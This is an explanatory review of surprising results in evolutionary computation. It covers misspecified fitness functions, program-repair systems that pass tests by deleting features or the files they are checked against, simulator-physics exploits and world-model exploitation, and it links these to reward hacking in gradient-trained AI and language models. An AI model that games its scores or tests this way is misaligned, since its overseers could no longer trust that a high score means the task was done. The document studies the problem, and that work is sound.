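# Surprises in Evolutionary Computation and What They Teach About Unanticipated AI Capabilities

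## How evolutionary search works and what counts as a surprise

Evolutionary computation is the branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating biological evolution. An evolutionary algorithm copies the candidate solutions in a collection, randomly changes the copies and keeps those that do better. Since the 1960s researchers have used such algorithms to design lenses and antennas, write programs, control robots and study evolution itself, and the results have often differed from what they expected.

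In a typical case from 2015, Antoine Cully and three colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they ran an evolutionary algorithm in a simulator to build up a large stock of gaits. The algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the team thought was impossible. But the algorithm found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) includes this story in a collection of 32 such cases, supplied by the researchers who witnessed them.

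### The evolutionary loop

A genome is the data that variation changes and that the algorithm uses to build a candidate solution. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two binary digits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so the genome is a string of 200 digits that encodes a whole journey, which is the candidate solution.

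The algorithm also needs a fitness function, the automatic measure it uses to choose which candidates to copy. For Mitchell's robot, the function counts the steps between the robot's final position and the exit, and fewer steps earn a higher score. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, and it can be a line of arithmetic, a physics simulator, a real chip, a person or another model. The goal is what the designer wanted, and it affects the search only to the extent that the score reflects it.

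With these parts in place, the loop runs as follows.

1. The algorithm generates a population of genomes, usually at random.
2. The evaluator gives each candidate a score.
3. The algorithm selects parents, favouring high scores. A good genome may become a parent several times and a poor one not at all.
4. It copies the parents. In many versions it also recombines them: it cuts two genomes at the same point and swaps the pieces.
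5. It mutates the copies, flipping a digit here and there at random.
6. The new genomes replace the old ones, and the loop returns to the second step.

Each pass is a generation, and Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more.

Of these parts, only the fitness function and the rule that turns a genome into a candidate solution depend on the problem, as Eiben and Smith (2015) point out in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. Selection uses only the fitness scores, and mutation and recombination depend only on the type of data in the genome. What the designer knows about the problem therefore influences the search only if it is built into one of those two parts, and nothing in Cully's set-up required the robot to stay upright.

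### Two generations by hand

*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, from the Virginia high school TJHSST, reprints David Goldberg's small example of the loop. The population has four genomes, each a five-digit binary number whose score is its square. The best possible genome is 11111, or 31, which scores 961.

| | Genomes | Numbers they encode | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01101, 11000, 01000, 10011 | 13, 24, 8, 19 | 169, 576, 64, 361 | 293 |
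| After one generation | 01100, 11001, 11011, 10000 | 12, 25, 27, 16 | 144, 625, 729, 256 | 439 |
| After two generations | 11011, 10000, 11001, 11011 | 27, 16, 25, 27 | 729, 256, 625, 729 | 585 |

Selection works like a weighted roulette wheel. The genome 11000 holds 576 of the 1,170 points in the starting population, so it has a 49 per cent chance at each draw, and in this run it becomes a parent twice. The genome 01000, with 64 points, is not selected. The algorithm then pairs the parents and swaps their ends. When it cuts 11000 and 10011 after the second digit, it gets 11011 and 10000. The first encodes 27 and scores higher than every genome in the starting population, although no digit has mutated.

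In the second generation, the wheel picks 27 twice and drops 12. Both pairs of parents happen to swap pieces that leave the offspring identical to the parents, so selection alone raises the average from 439 to 585.

The population has also lost its only 1 in the middle position, which was in the discarded 12, written 01100. Swapping alone can no longer produce a number above 27, and reaching 31 now requires a mutation of the middle digit. Mitchell gives one flip per thousand digits as an example of a mutation rate. At that rate, the required flip would take about 250 generations to appear in a population of four copies of 27. What an evolutionary search finds therefore depends on chance and on the details of variation as well as on the score.

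Anyone can check all 32 genomes in this example by hand, but real searches are far larger. Mitchell describes an experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. His population had twenty members, and their genomes had 70 positions with two options each. That makes about a billion trillion possible strategies, too many for anyone to list in advance what the search might find.

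### Where the cases come from

Three fields supply most of the cases, and they differ chiefly in what does the evaluating.

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. The genome is often a tree whose nodes are basic operations, so mutation can replace a node or a branch, and recombination can copy a branch of one program into another. The evaluator runs each program on examples or tests. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025), which combines evolution with language models, scores each program by its average accuracy on examples with known answers and uses program length to break ties. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, counts how many tests a modified program passes. The tests stand in for everything the programmer means by "working", and people usually write them with human programmers in mind.

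Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems, here mainly populations of programs that copy themselves. In its purest form, it has no set score. The programs compete for memory to store their genomes and processor time to copy them, and those that keep copying themselves remain. Tom Ray built the best-known early system, Tierra, in 1990. It deliberately made copying unreliable so that mutations would occur, and it removed the oldest programs and those that generated the most errors. Avida, a later platform, starts from a short hand-written program that can only reproduce. Experimenters can add rewards, such as letting a program run faster when it performs a calculation. Many Avida experiments therefore combine survival with something close to a score.

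In evolved hardware, an algorithm evolves the layout of a circuit, often by testing each candidate on a real chip. Adrian Thompson used a chip with reconfigurable connections to evolve a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. Candidates were scored on the chip itself instead of in a simulator, so any physical effect in the chip could change the result, including effects that circuit designers normally leave out of their calculations.

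Evolved robots and simulated creatures, such as the elbow-walker, fall into more than one of these categories. A physics simulator usually evaluates them by scoring their behaviour, which depends on their surroundings as well as their genome.

### Surprise as a departure from expectations

An algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it because, for many programs, nobody can work out the result without running them. Lehman and colleagues cite this well-known finding from theoretical computer science. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model.

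Under this definition, whether a result is a surprise depends partly on the experimenter. An experienced researcher may foresee a result that surprises a student. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers develop better intuitions with experience, though even experienced ones get comical results from a new simulator. Once someone has explained a result, it looks obvious, and readers tend to underestimate how unexpected it was. Outsiders can seldom check a report of surprise, but some cases leave stronger evidence, such as a robot built on the assumption that a task was impossible, or an experiment whose design fails because of the result.

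Lehman and colleagues sort their cases into four rough groups.

- Misspecified fitness functions: the score rewards something other than what the experimenter had in mind. Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, and tall, rigid bodies evolved that simply fell over.
- Unintended debugging: the search turns up a fault in software or hardware that nobody knew about.
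- Exceeded expectations: the solution is legitimate, and better or stranger than the experimenters thought possible. The elbow-walking robot belongs here.
- Convergence with biology: the result resembles something in nature, although nobody built the resemblance in. Some soft-bodied simulated robots evolved opposing muscle groups and crawled like inchworms.

The fourth group classifies results by what they look like, while the others classify them by how they relate to the experimenter's intention. A simpler division is more useful for judging what a system can do.

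### Exploits and valid unexpected solutions

An exploit is a solution that earns a high score without achieving the goal. A valid unexpected solution achieves the goal in a way the experimenters had not foreseen or had thought impossible.

A 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin produced a clear example of an exploit. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one entrant had evolved a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network evolved to choose extremely distant squares right away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way, but those wins don't show that it could play tic-tac-toe.

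In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether they were on the trail and which way it turned, but not where it ended. The experimenters expected the best organism to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty, but they had underestimated what their system could do. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end of the trail, and got a perfect score.

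The two kinds of surprise reveal opposite errors. After an exploit, the score overstates the system's ability at the task, and the evaluator needs fixing. A valid unexpected solution shows that experts underestimated what the system could do or what the problem allowed. A researcher who calls both "creativity" cannot tell whether to doubt the score or the experts' expectations.

The division also doesn't follow the four groups neatly. Lehman and colleagues classify the case of a simulated robot arm as unintended debugging. A software fault had disabled the arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its target by swinging its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. This revealed a bug, but it also achieved the goal. The distinction hardly applies to Tierra, because Ray set no task that a program could fail to do. The distinction also depends heavily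 on how one states the goal. A fixed step count works well for one trail, but an organism that relied on it would stop in the wrong place on a trail of another length.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that gathers 26 cases from other kinds of machine learning. They treat superhuman play in Go and poker separately from what they call reward hacking, but say that the same optimization process drives both. They also divide the exploits by remedy. If the score itself is at fault, the designer has to change what it rewards, while a fault in the environment requires repairing a bug or enforcing a rule everyone had taken for granted.

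### The other ways of training

Designers train most of today's AI systems, which are neural networks, by gradient descent rather than evolution. Gradient descent measures the error in a network's output, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. It usually improves a single network over many repetitions, whereas an evolutionary algorithm works with a population of competing candidates.

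Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A household robot might gain reward for putting a mug in the sink and lose reward for breaking it. The term describes the kind of feedback, not the method used to adjust the system, which is now usually gradient descent.

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns by gradient descent to predict a large body of text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills, such as mathematics and programming.

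A reward, like a fitness score, also stands in for a goal. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it could push things into the wrong cupboards and under tables. This clearly resembles Sims's falling creatures, but a resemblance between anecdotes proves little. A collection of anecdotes chosen because they are surprising can show that surprises happen, but not how often or under what conditions.

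Two questions remain. The first is which features of the evolutionary systems predicted the surprises: a loose score, a faulty simulator, a physical medium with unlisted effects, competition among programs, or the way variation worked. The second is whether the lessons transfer to networks trained by gradient descent, including language models. One reason to expect that they do is that both kinds of search optimize a number that stands in for a goal. But an evolutionary algorithm uses only the score of each whole candidate, while gradient descent uses information about every parameter, and a language model starts reinforcement learning after it has already been trained on a great deal of human text.

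## When the score leaves out part of the goal

A score can mislead a search even when the evaluator has no bugs, because its author may have left out something that mattered. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way in which evolutionary algorithms surprise the people who run them. Many of the experimenters surprised in this way changed the score or the test and ran the search again, and the second result is often more informative than the first.

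### Falling instead of walking or jumping

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks, together with the networks that drove their joints. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, but the score was based on average speed and did not depend on where the speed came from. Tall creatures scored well by falling over, which turned the energy stored in their height into motion. The test lasted only ten simulated seconds, so a single fall could raise the average a lot. Some creatures added a somersault to keep moving.

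Sims kept the score and changed the start of the test. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable low point, and only then began to measure speed. Tall bodies had therefore already fallen when the scoring began. With this change, the search produced creatures that shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or walked like lizards on the corners of their blocks. (Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, which is a different kind of fault.)

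Peter Krčah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall, static towers whose centre of gravity was high without any movement. He then scored each creature by how far above the ground its initially lowest block got. A motionless tower now gained nothing from its height, and some scores rose nearly tenfold.

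When Krčah watched these record-breakers, he found that they weren't jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The second score failed because it measured the height of one particular block. If it had measured whichever block was lowest at each moment, the flip would have earned very little, because the head was near the ground by then. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, and he got some simple jumpers.

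### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg, the program-repair system that counts how many tests a modified program passes, produced a series of exploits. Westley Weimer, one of its developers, described them in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. His first example is a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The team supplied five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none checked that POST still worked. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

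Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, presumably because no human programmer would need to be told. Here too, more tests led to a better repair.

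In another experiment, the team scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the comparison gave full marks when they were missing. Every program was scored against the same files, so the others got perfect scores too, without inheriting the code that deleted them.

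A limit on processor time was meant to catch programs that never finished, but it led to programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. The score also didn't count emails, and some candidates sent the developers so many that Amazon's cloud service warned them that they looked like spammers.

Lehman and colleagues report that in these cases the experimenters eventually got properly repaired programs by updating the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Weimer also suggests checking, before the search begins, whether the tests could be passed by an empty program, one stuck in an endless loop, or one that always crashes. The last check came from experience. Two pieces of test software once reported errors in incompatible ways, so a crash registered as a pass, and GenProg "repaired" the program by making it crash every time.

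Such checks catch only crude exploits. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that any set of tests is partial, so a program can always be written that passes them all and still fails the full requirement. Researchers now also judge repairs with tests that the search never used, with automatically generated inputs, and by comparison with the human developer's own fix.

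But a score's omissions don't always matter in practice. Le Goues and colleagues describe a repair to the web language PHP that closed a security hole but stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. They ran 12,000 past requests through the repaired version, and the share with different results was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Like the removal of POST, this repair deleted a feature, but these users hardly ever needed it.

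### A shortcut in the order of the food

Even when the formula for the score is right, the test conditions can let a candidate avoid the task. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied why neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. The simulated agents met the same objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them, so that they could learn which were food and which were poison. The team had already randomized which objects were edible in each generation, so that evolution could not take the shortcut of building the answer into the genome.

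High-scoring networks nevertheless evolved with almost no connections, and they used little of what the agents could sense. They seemed to recognise poison without sensing it. Lehman and colleagues explain that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its last result. If the last object was food, the next would be poison. The networks therefore scored highly for learning without learning anything about the objects.

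The team randomised the order, and the shortcut stopped working. They then returned to their original question and concluded that networks divided into separate modules learn new skills while forgetting less. Without the fix, they would have measured learning and forgetting on a task that didn't require networks to learn or remember anything.

### Requirements that experts took for granted

In lens design, carbon chemistry and geology, the scores came from specialists or from standard practice in the field. These scores left out parts of the goal that no specialist would have thought to write down.

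*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) took on a problem from a 1990 conference, where lens designers had competed to design a four-lens system. The score was the size of the blurred spot the system makes from a point of light. The best conference entry had a spot of 0.00218 mm, which experts believed was the best possible. An evolved design reached 0.00167 mm, 23 per cent smaller, but it was 23 metres long. Lehman and colleagues add that one lens alone was over 20 metres thick. They give the improvement as a factor of two, which doesn't match Gagné and colleagues' own figures. The design was within the stated rules, which set no limit on size.

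The same group also worked on a practical imaging lens whose specification did include size limits, such as a maximum of 44 mm from the first lens to the detector. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) compares the evolved lens with one that human experts designed in about 40 hours. As designed, the evolved lens was almost twice as good. The group then simulated 20 manufactured copies of each, with small random errors in thickness, alignment and glass quality. The errors increased the blur by an average of 300 per cent in the human design and 850 per cent in the evolved one, which eliminated the evolved lens's advantage.

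The size limits had worked, but the score still left out sensitivity to manufacturing errors. This second omission was harder to notice because the fragile lens looked like a success until someone ran the extra analysis, whereas a 23-metre lens is obviously absurd. Thibault and colleagues suggest adding sensitivity as a second score, as the group had already done with cost.

William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They scored each arrangement by its energy, which they calculated with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm reached a very low energy by placing every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different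 physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. They had probably tested the model only on arrangements that a physicist would consider, so their tests could not show how it behaved on others.

The geological case gives the clearest evidence that the score was at fault, because the experimenters knew the right answer. Oil prospectors set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes from below to try to work out how fast sound travels through each part of the rock. Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, describe a search that evolved maps of these speeds. The search scored each map with a standard measure called semblance, which processes the recordings as if the map were correct, then checks whether the echoes line up horizontally, as they would with a correct map. A wrong map can also make the echoes line up.

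In *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*, Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999) tested the method on artificial recordings made from a known underground structure. Some absurd maps scored better than the true one, including maps with a slow layer between two very fast ones. The paper reports an expert's view that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept such layers. A longer or better search would not have helped, because the true map did not have the highest score.

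A second score simulated the sound waves travelling through a proposed map and compared the result with the recordings. It didn't favour absurd maps in tests on coarse grids, but it was too slow for detailed ones. The team therefore alternated between five to ten generations with semblance and two to five with the simulation, which eliminated the absurd maps. The best maps had an average error of about 12 per cent, and less than 5 per cent over three quarters of the area. This took 20,000 evaluations with each score and 200 hours of computing.

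### Goodhart's law as a sum

Lehman and colleagues compare these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. A small model shows why the law holds and why its effects range from minor to disastrous.

Suppose that each candidate's score s is the sum of its value v, meaning how well it achieves the goal, and an error e. The value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0. The value has variance 1 and the error has variance σ². The variance of the score is then 1 + σ², and the value contributes 1 of that total. For normal distributions, the best estimate of the value is the score multiplied by the value's share of the variance:

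E[v | s] = s / (1 + σ²)

If σ² is 1, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. If σ² is 9, its expected value is only 0.4. Choosing the highest score selects for both quality and luck, so the top candidate's score usually overstates its value. The formula doesn't depend on how the candidates arose, so it applies to any method that picks out high scorers.

This version of Goodhart's law is fairly harmless. The winner is worse than its score, but a higher score still means a higher expected value, so further search still helps. Punch's result was different, because his superposed atoms were not even a fairly good structure.

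Rare, very large errors behave differently. Suppose that σ² is 1 for ordinary candidates, but that 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 20 regardless of its value, and that the average value of exploits is 0. An ordinary candidate would have to be about 14 standard deviations above the mean to score 20, so in practice only exploits do. The formula would predict a value of 10 for them, but their expected value is 0, the same as for a candidate chosen at random. Higher scores still indicate higher value among ordinary candidates, but a score of 20 indicates only that the candidate is an exploit.

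### How search effort makes exploits likely

If a fraction p of all candidates are exploits, the chance of finding at least one in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 1 per cent for 100 trials and 63 per cent for 10,000. A sample of 10,000 contains one exploit on average, but some samples contain two or three and others contain none.

The table combines this calculation with the model above. It gives the average value of the highest-scoring candidate, first with no exploits and then when 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit.

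| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Value of the winner, no exploits | Value of the winner, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.10 | 0.00 |

More search always gives a better winner when there are no exploits, but when there are, the winner's value rises at first and then collapses. Between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, the winner's average score rises from about 6 to about 15, while its average value falls by half. An experimenter who watched only the score would think the search was going very well, as Krčah might have when his scores rose tenfold.

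The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and experimenters rarely know the real one. But the calculation shows why a small trial run is weak evidence that a score is safe. At this rate, 99 per cent of trial runs with 100 candidates each would contain no exploit. Sims typically used populations of 300 and replaced four fifths of them in each generation, so a run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures. That many independent samples would have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one exploit.

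### What inheritance changes

Each candidate in an evolutionary search is a changed copy of earlier ones that scored well, so the candidates are not independent samples, and an exploit spreads once it appears. Suppose one exploit in a population of 100 scores ten times as much as each other candidate, and parents are chosen by the weighted roulette wheel. Without mutation or recombination, the exploit would on average have about 9 copies after one generation, 50 after two and 91 after three. From then on, nearly all new candidates are variations on the exploit.

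Inheritance matters even more if a partial exploit already scores well. Suppose an exploit needs two mutations, each with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any copy. Both will occur together in only 1 copy in 10,000, so independent sampling would need about 10,000 copies to find the exploit. But if the first mutation raises the score by itself, the search needs about 100 copies to find it, a few generations to spread it, and about 100 more copies to find the second, for a total of a few hundred copies.

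Krčah's towers fit this pattern, because each small increase in height raises the centre of gravity, and with it the score. A jump needs several parts to push at the right moment, and a badly timed push may not raise the score at all. The deleted target files seem to be the opposite case, because there is no obvious way to delete a file partially and the perfect scores appeared suddenly.

Inheritance can also make an exploit less likely. If the intermediate steps toward the exploit score badly, selection removes them, and the population gathers around ordinary solutions instead of sampling widely. The chance of finding an exploit therefore depends on how many exist, which partial solutions the score rewards, and which changes mutation can make.

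The spread of one exploit may also explain why a single patch is often not enough. While copies of the first exploit fill the population, the search hardly tests anything else, so other gaps in the score stay hidden until the experimenters close the first one. Punch's physicists and Krčah both found a second exploit after patching the first.

Alternating between two scores, as the geologists' collaborators did, works better in principle because a candidate has to do well on both. If 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits each score, and exploiting one is unrelated to exploiting the other, only 1 in 100 million exploits both. A partial exploit of one score also tends to die out while the other is in use, before it can develop. But the advantage depends on the two scores having different weaknesses. Two scores that rely on the same mistaken assumption would share many exploits.

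## When the simulated world has faults

Even a well-chosen score misleads if the simulator miscalculates what a candidate does. All simulators contain errors, because they advance time in steps, round their numbers and leave out most of physics. These errors are usually too small to matter in ordinary movement, but an evolutionary search also tries unusual movements. If an error helps one candidate, that candidate leaves more offspring, and the offspring that enlarge the error leave even more. After many generations, the highest-scoring solutions may depend entirely on an error nobody had noticed.

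### How a time step creates energy

A mass on a frictionless spring shows how quickly a small error can grow. Its position x changes at the rate v, its velocity. The velocity changes at the rate −ω²x, where ω measures how fast the mass oscillates. The simplest way to simulate this motion, the explicit Euler method, treats both rates as constant during a short time step h:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

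The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this expression produces two terms in xv, which cancel, and leaves:

new energy = (1 + (ωh)²) × old energy

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and about 2.7-fold in 100 steps, which takes about one and a half swings. With faster motion, where ωh is 0.2, it grows about 50-fold in 100 steps.

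The energy gain also rises smoothly with ωh. If the spring oscillates a tenth faster, raising ωh from 0.1 to 0.11, it has 23 per cent more energy after 100 steps. A search can therefore reach this exploit through a series of small improvements. Halving the time step reduces the problem but does not remove it. Over the same simulated time, the energy grows 1.65-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

Karl Sims first used the Euler method for his swimming creatures. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring illustrates the problem, but its formula can't be used to calculate how much energy Sims's creatures gained, because they had joints, muscles and water resistance. The system he published used a more accurate method, which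 estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

### Collisions that push too hard

Sims's jumping creatures found a different fault, in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air. (Agents trained by gradient descent to play hide-and-seek later exploited a physics engine too.)

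Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that smaller bodies were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

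A rough calculation shows why a longer step helped. Suppose the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k. A cell of mass m moving down at speed v can sink by up to vh in one step before it meets any resistance. The spring then holds up to ½k(vh)² of energy that the cell did no work to store. The cell's kinetic energy is ½mv², so the spring's energy is up to (k/m)h² times as large. For a mass on a spring, k/m equals ω², so this ratio is (ωh)² again. Sims's swimmers could increase this quantity by moving faster, and Cheney's robots could do so by shrinking.

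Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. The original time-step rule had been a sensible way to save computing time as long as selection didn't favor bodies that benefited from its errors.

### Numbers too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

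The solutions created a force too large for the program to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, just as a four-digit counter shows 0000 after 9999. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. Unlike with the Euler error, evolution could not reach this exploit gradually, because a larger force means more stress until the number overflows. The exploit probably appeared so early because many random controllers braked hard enough to trigger it. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software bugs.

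The tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents also relied on very large numbers. It chose its moves through an exponential function, so it could output moves to extremely distant squares. A board a million squares on each side has a trillion squares, far more than a student's program could store in 1997. If the network's outputs had been limited to nearby squares, the opponents' fault would have stayed hidden.

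### Bugs in video games

NERO, a video game released in 2005, lets players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots will learn to walk around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

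Games can also still have bugs after people have played them for decades. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks with about 1.7 million parameters to play Atari games. In each generation, they tested 798 randomly altered copies of the current network and combined the best 50 into the next one. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of platforms, the search found two strange strategies.

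In one, the character repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, however, report that the character does lose a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to gain another. If so, the game may have worked as designed, and the fault was in using its points to measure success.

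The other strategy clearly relies on a bug. The character completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score rises rapidly. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

Only one of three training runs produced this result. Each test game began with a random delay, which kept the network from repeating the exploit reliably, and 22 of 30 games ended with low scores. The successful games scored so high that the average was still 263,242, more than ten times the previous record. The standard deviation was 433,050, so the average is not typical of either the successful games or the failures.

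Simulator faults can also hide an ability. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game that was long very hard for learning algorithms. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places in a game before exploring further. In the standard Atari simulator, a *Montezuma's Revenge* score above 1 million rolled over and produced a reward of −1 million, which would have penalized the best play. No earlier system had scored highly enough to reveal the fault. After the team fixed it, Go-Explore substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million.

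### Simulators learned from data

Instead of writing a simulator by hand, researchers can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens next. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a task in the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks to compress each image and to predict both the next image and whether the player dies. They then evolved a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 in the real game counted as success.

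In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. It could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game. The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play seldom produced. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

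The model predicts a range of possible next images and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
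| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers that scored highest in the model did no better than random play in the real game. With the model's randomness raised to a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored lower than they did in the model but more than five times as high in the real game. The added randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the task too hard to learn well.

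The failure at the lowest temperature, 0.10, was slightly different. The monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could get a nearly perfect score without skill or an exploit. The results also don't show how to choose a temperature without the real game, since 0.10 gave the highest score in the model.

### Why a more accurate model may not be enough

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is very general. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as one of these controllers. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and policies whose probabilities of choosing each action can vary continuously. Except where all policies are equally good, any model that doesn't rank the policies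 exactly as the real environment does is exploitable. The same is true among only the policies that are close to the best.

At each policy, one direction of adjustment raises the model's estimate fastest, and one raises the true value fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small adjustment to it raises the estimate while lowering the true value. The directions agree everywhere only if the model and reality rank all policies alike. This argument doesn't depend on the search method, so it applies to both evolution and gradient descent.

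But the proof shows only that a misranked pair exists. The pair may differ by a trivial amount, and a search may never find it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a model can safely look. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. To rule out any pair on which the model and reality disagree by more than one full step's reward in each direction, the number of steps over which rewards count should be at most:

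H = 1 + 1/√δ

An error of 1 per cent allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101. A model that is a hundred times more accurate is therefore guaranteed safe for only about nine times as long. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many models will do better, but it explains why good predictions of the next image are weak evidence that a model will stay accurate over a game of 2,100 steps.

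Faulty scores are slightly less troublesome than faulty models in this respect. For any finite list of policies, apart from one degenerate case, there is some imperfect score that never reverses the policies' true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee does not hold for imperfect models.

### Noise and the reality gap

The reality gap is the loss of performance when a solution evolved or trained in simulation is used in the real world. Testing every candidate on a real robot would avoid it, but this is slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a real robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to move around without collisions. (Real hardware also has physical effects of its own that a search can use, as evolved circuits show.)

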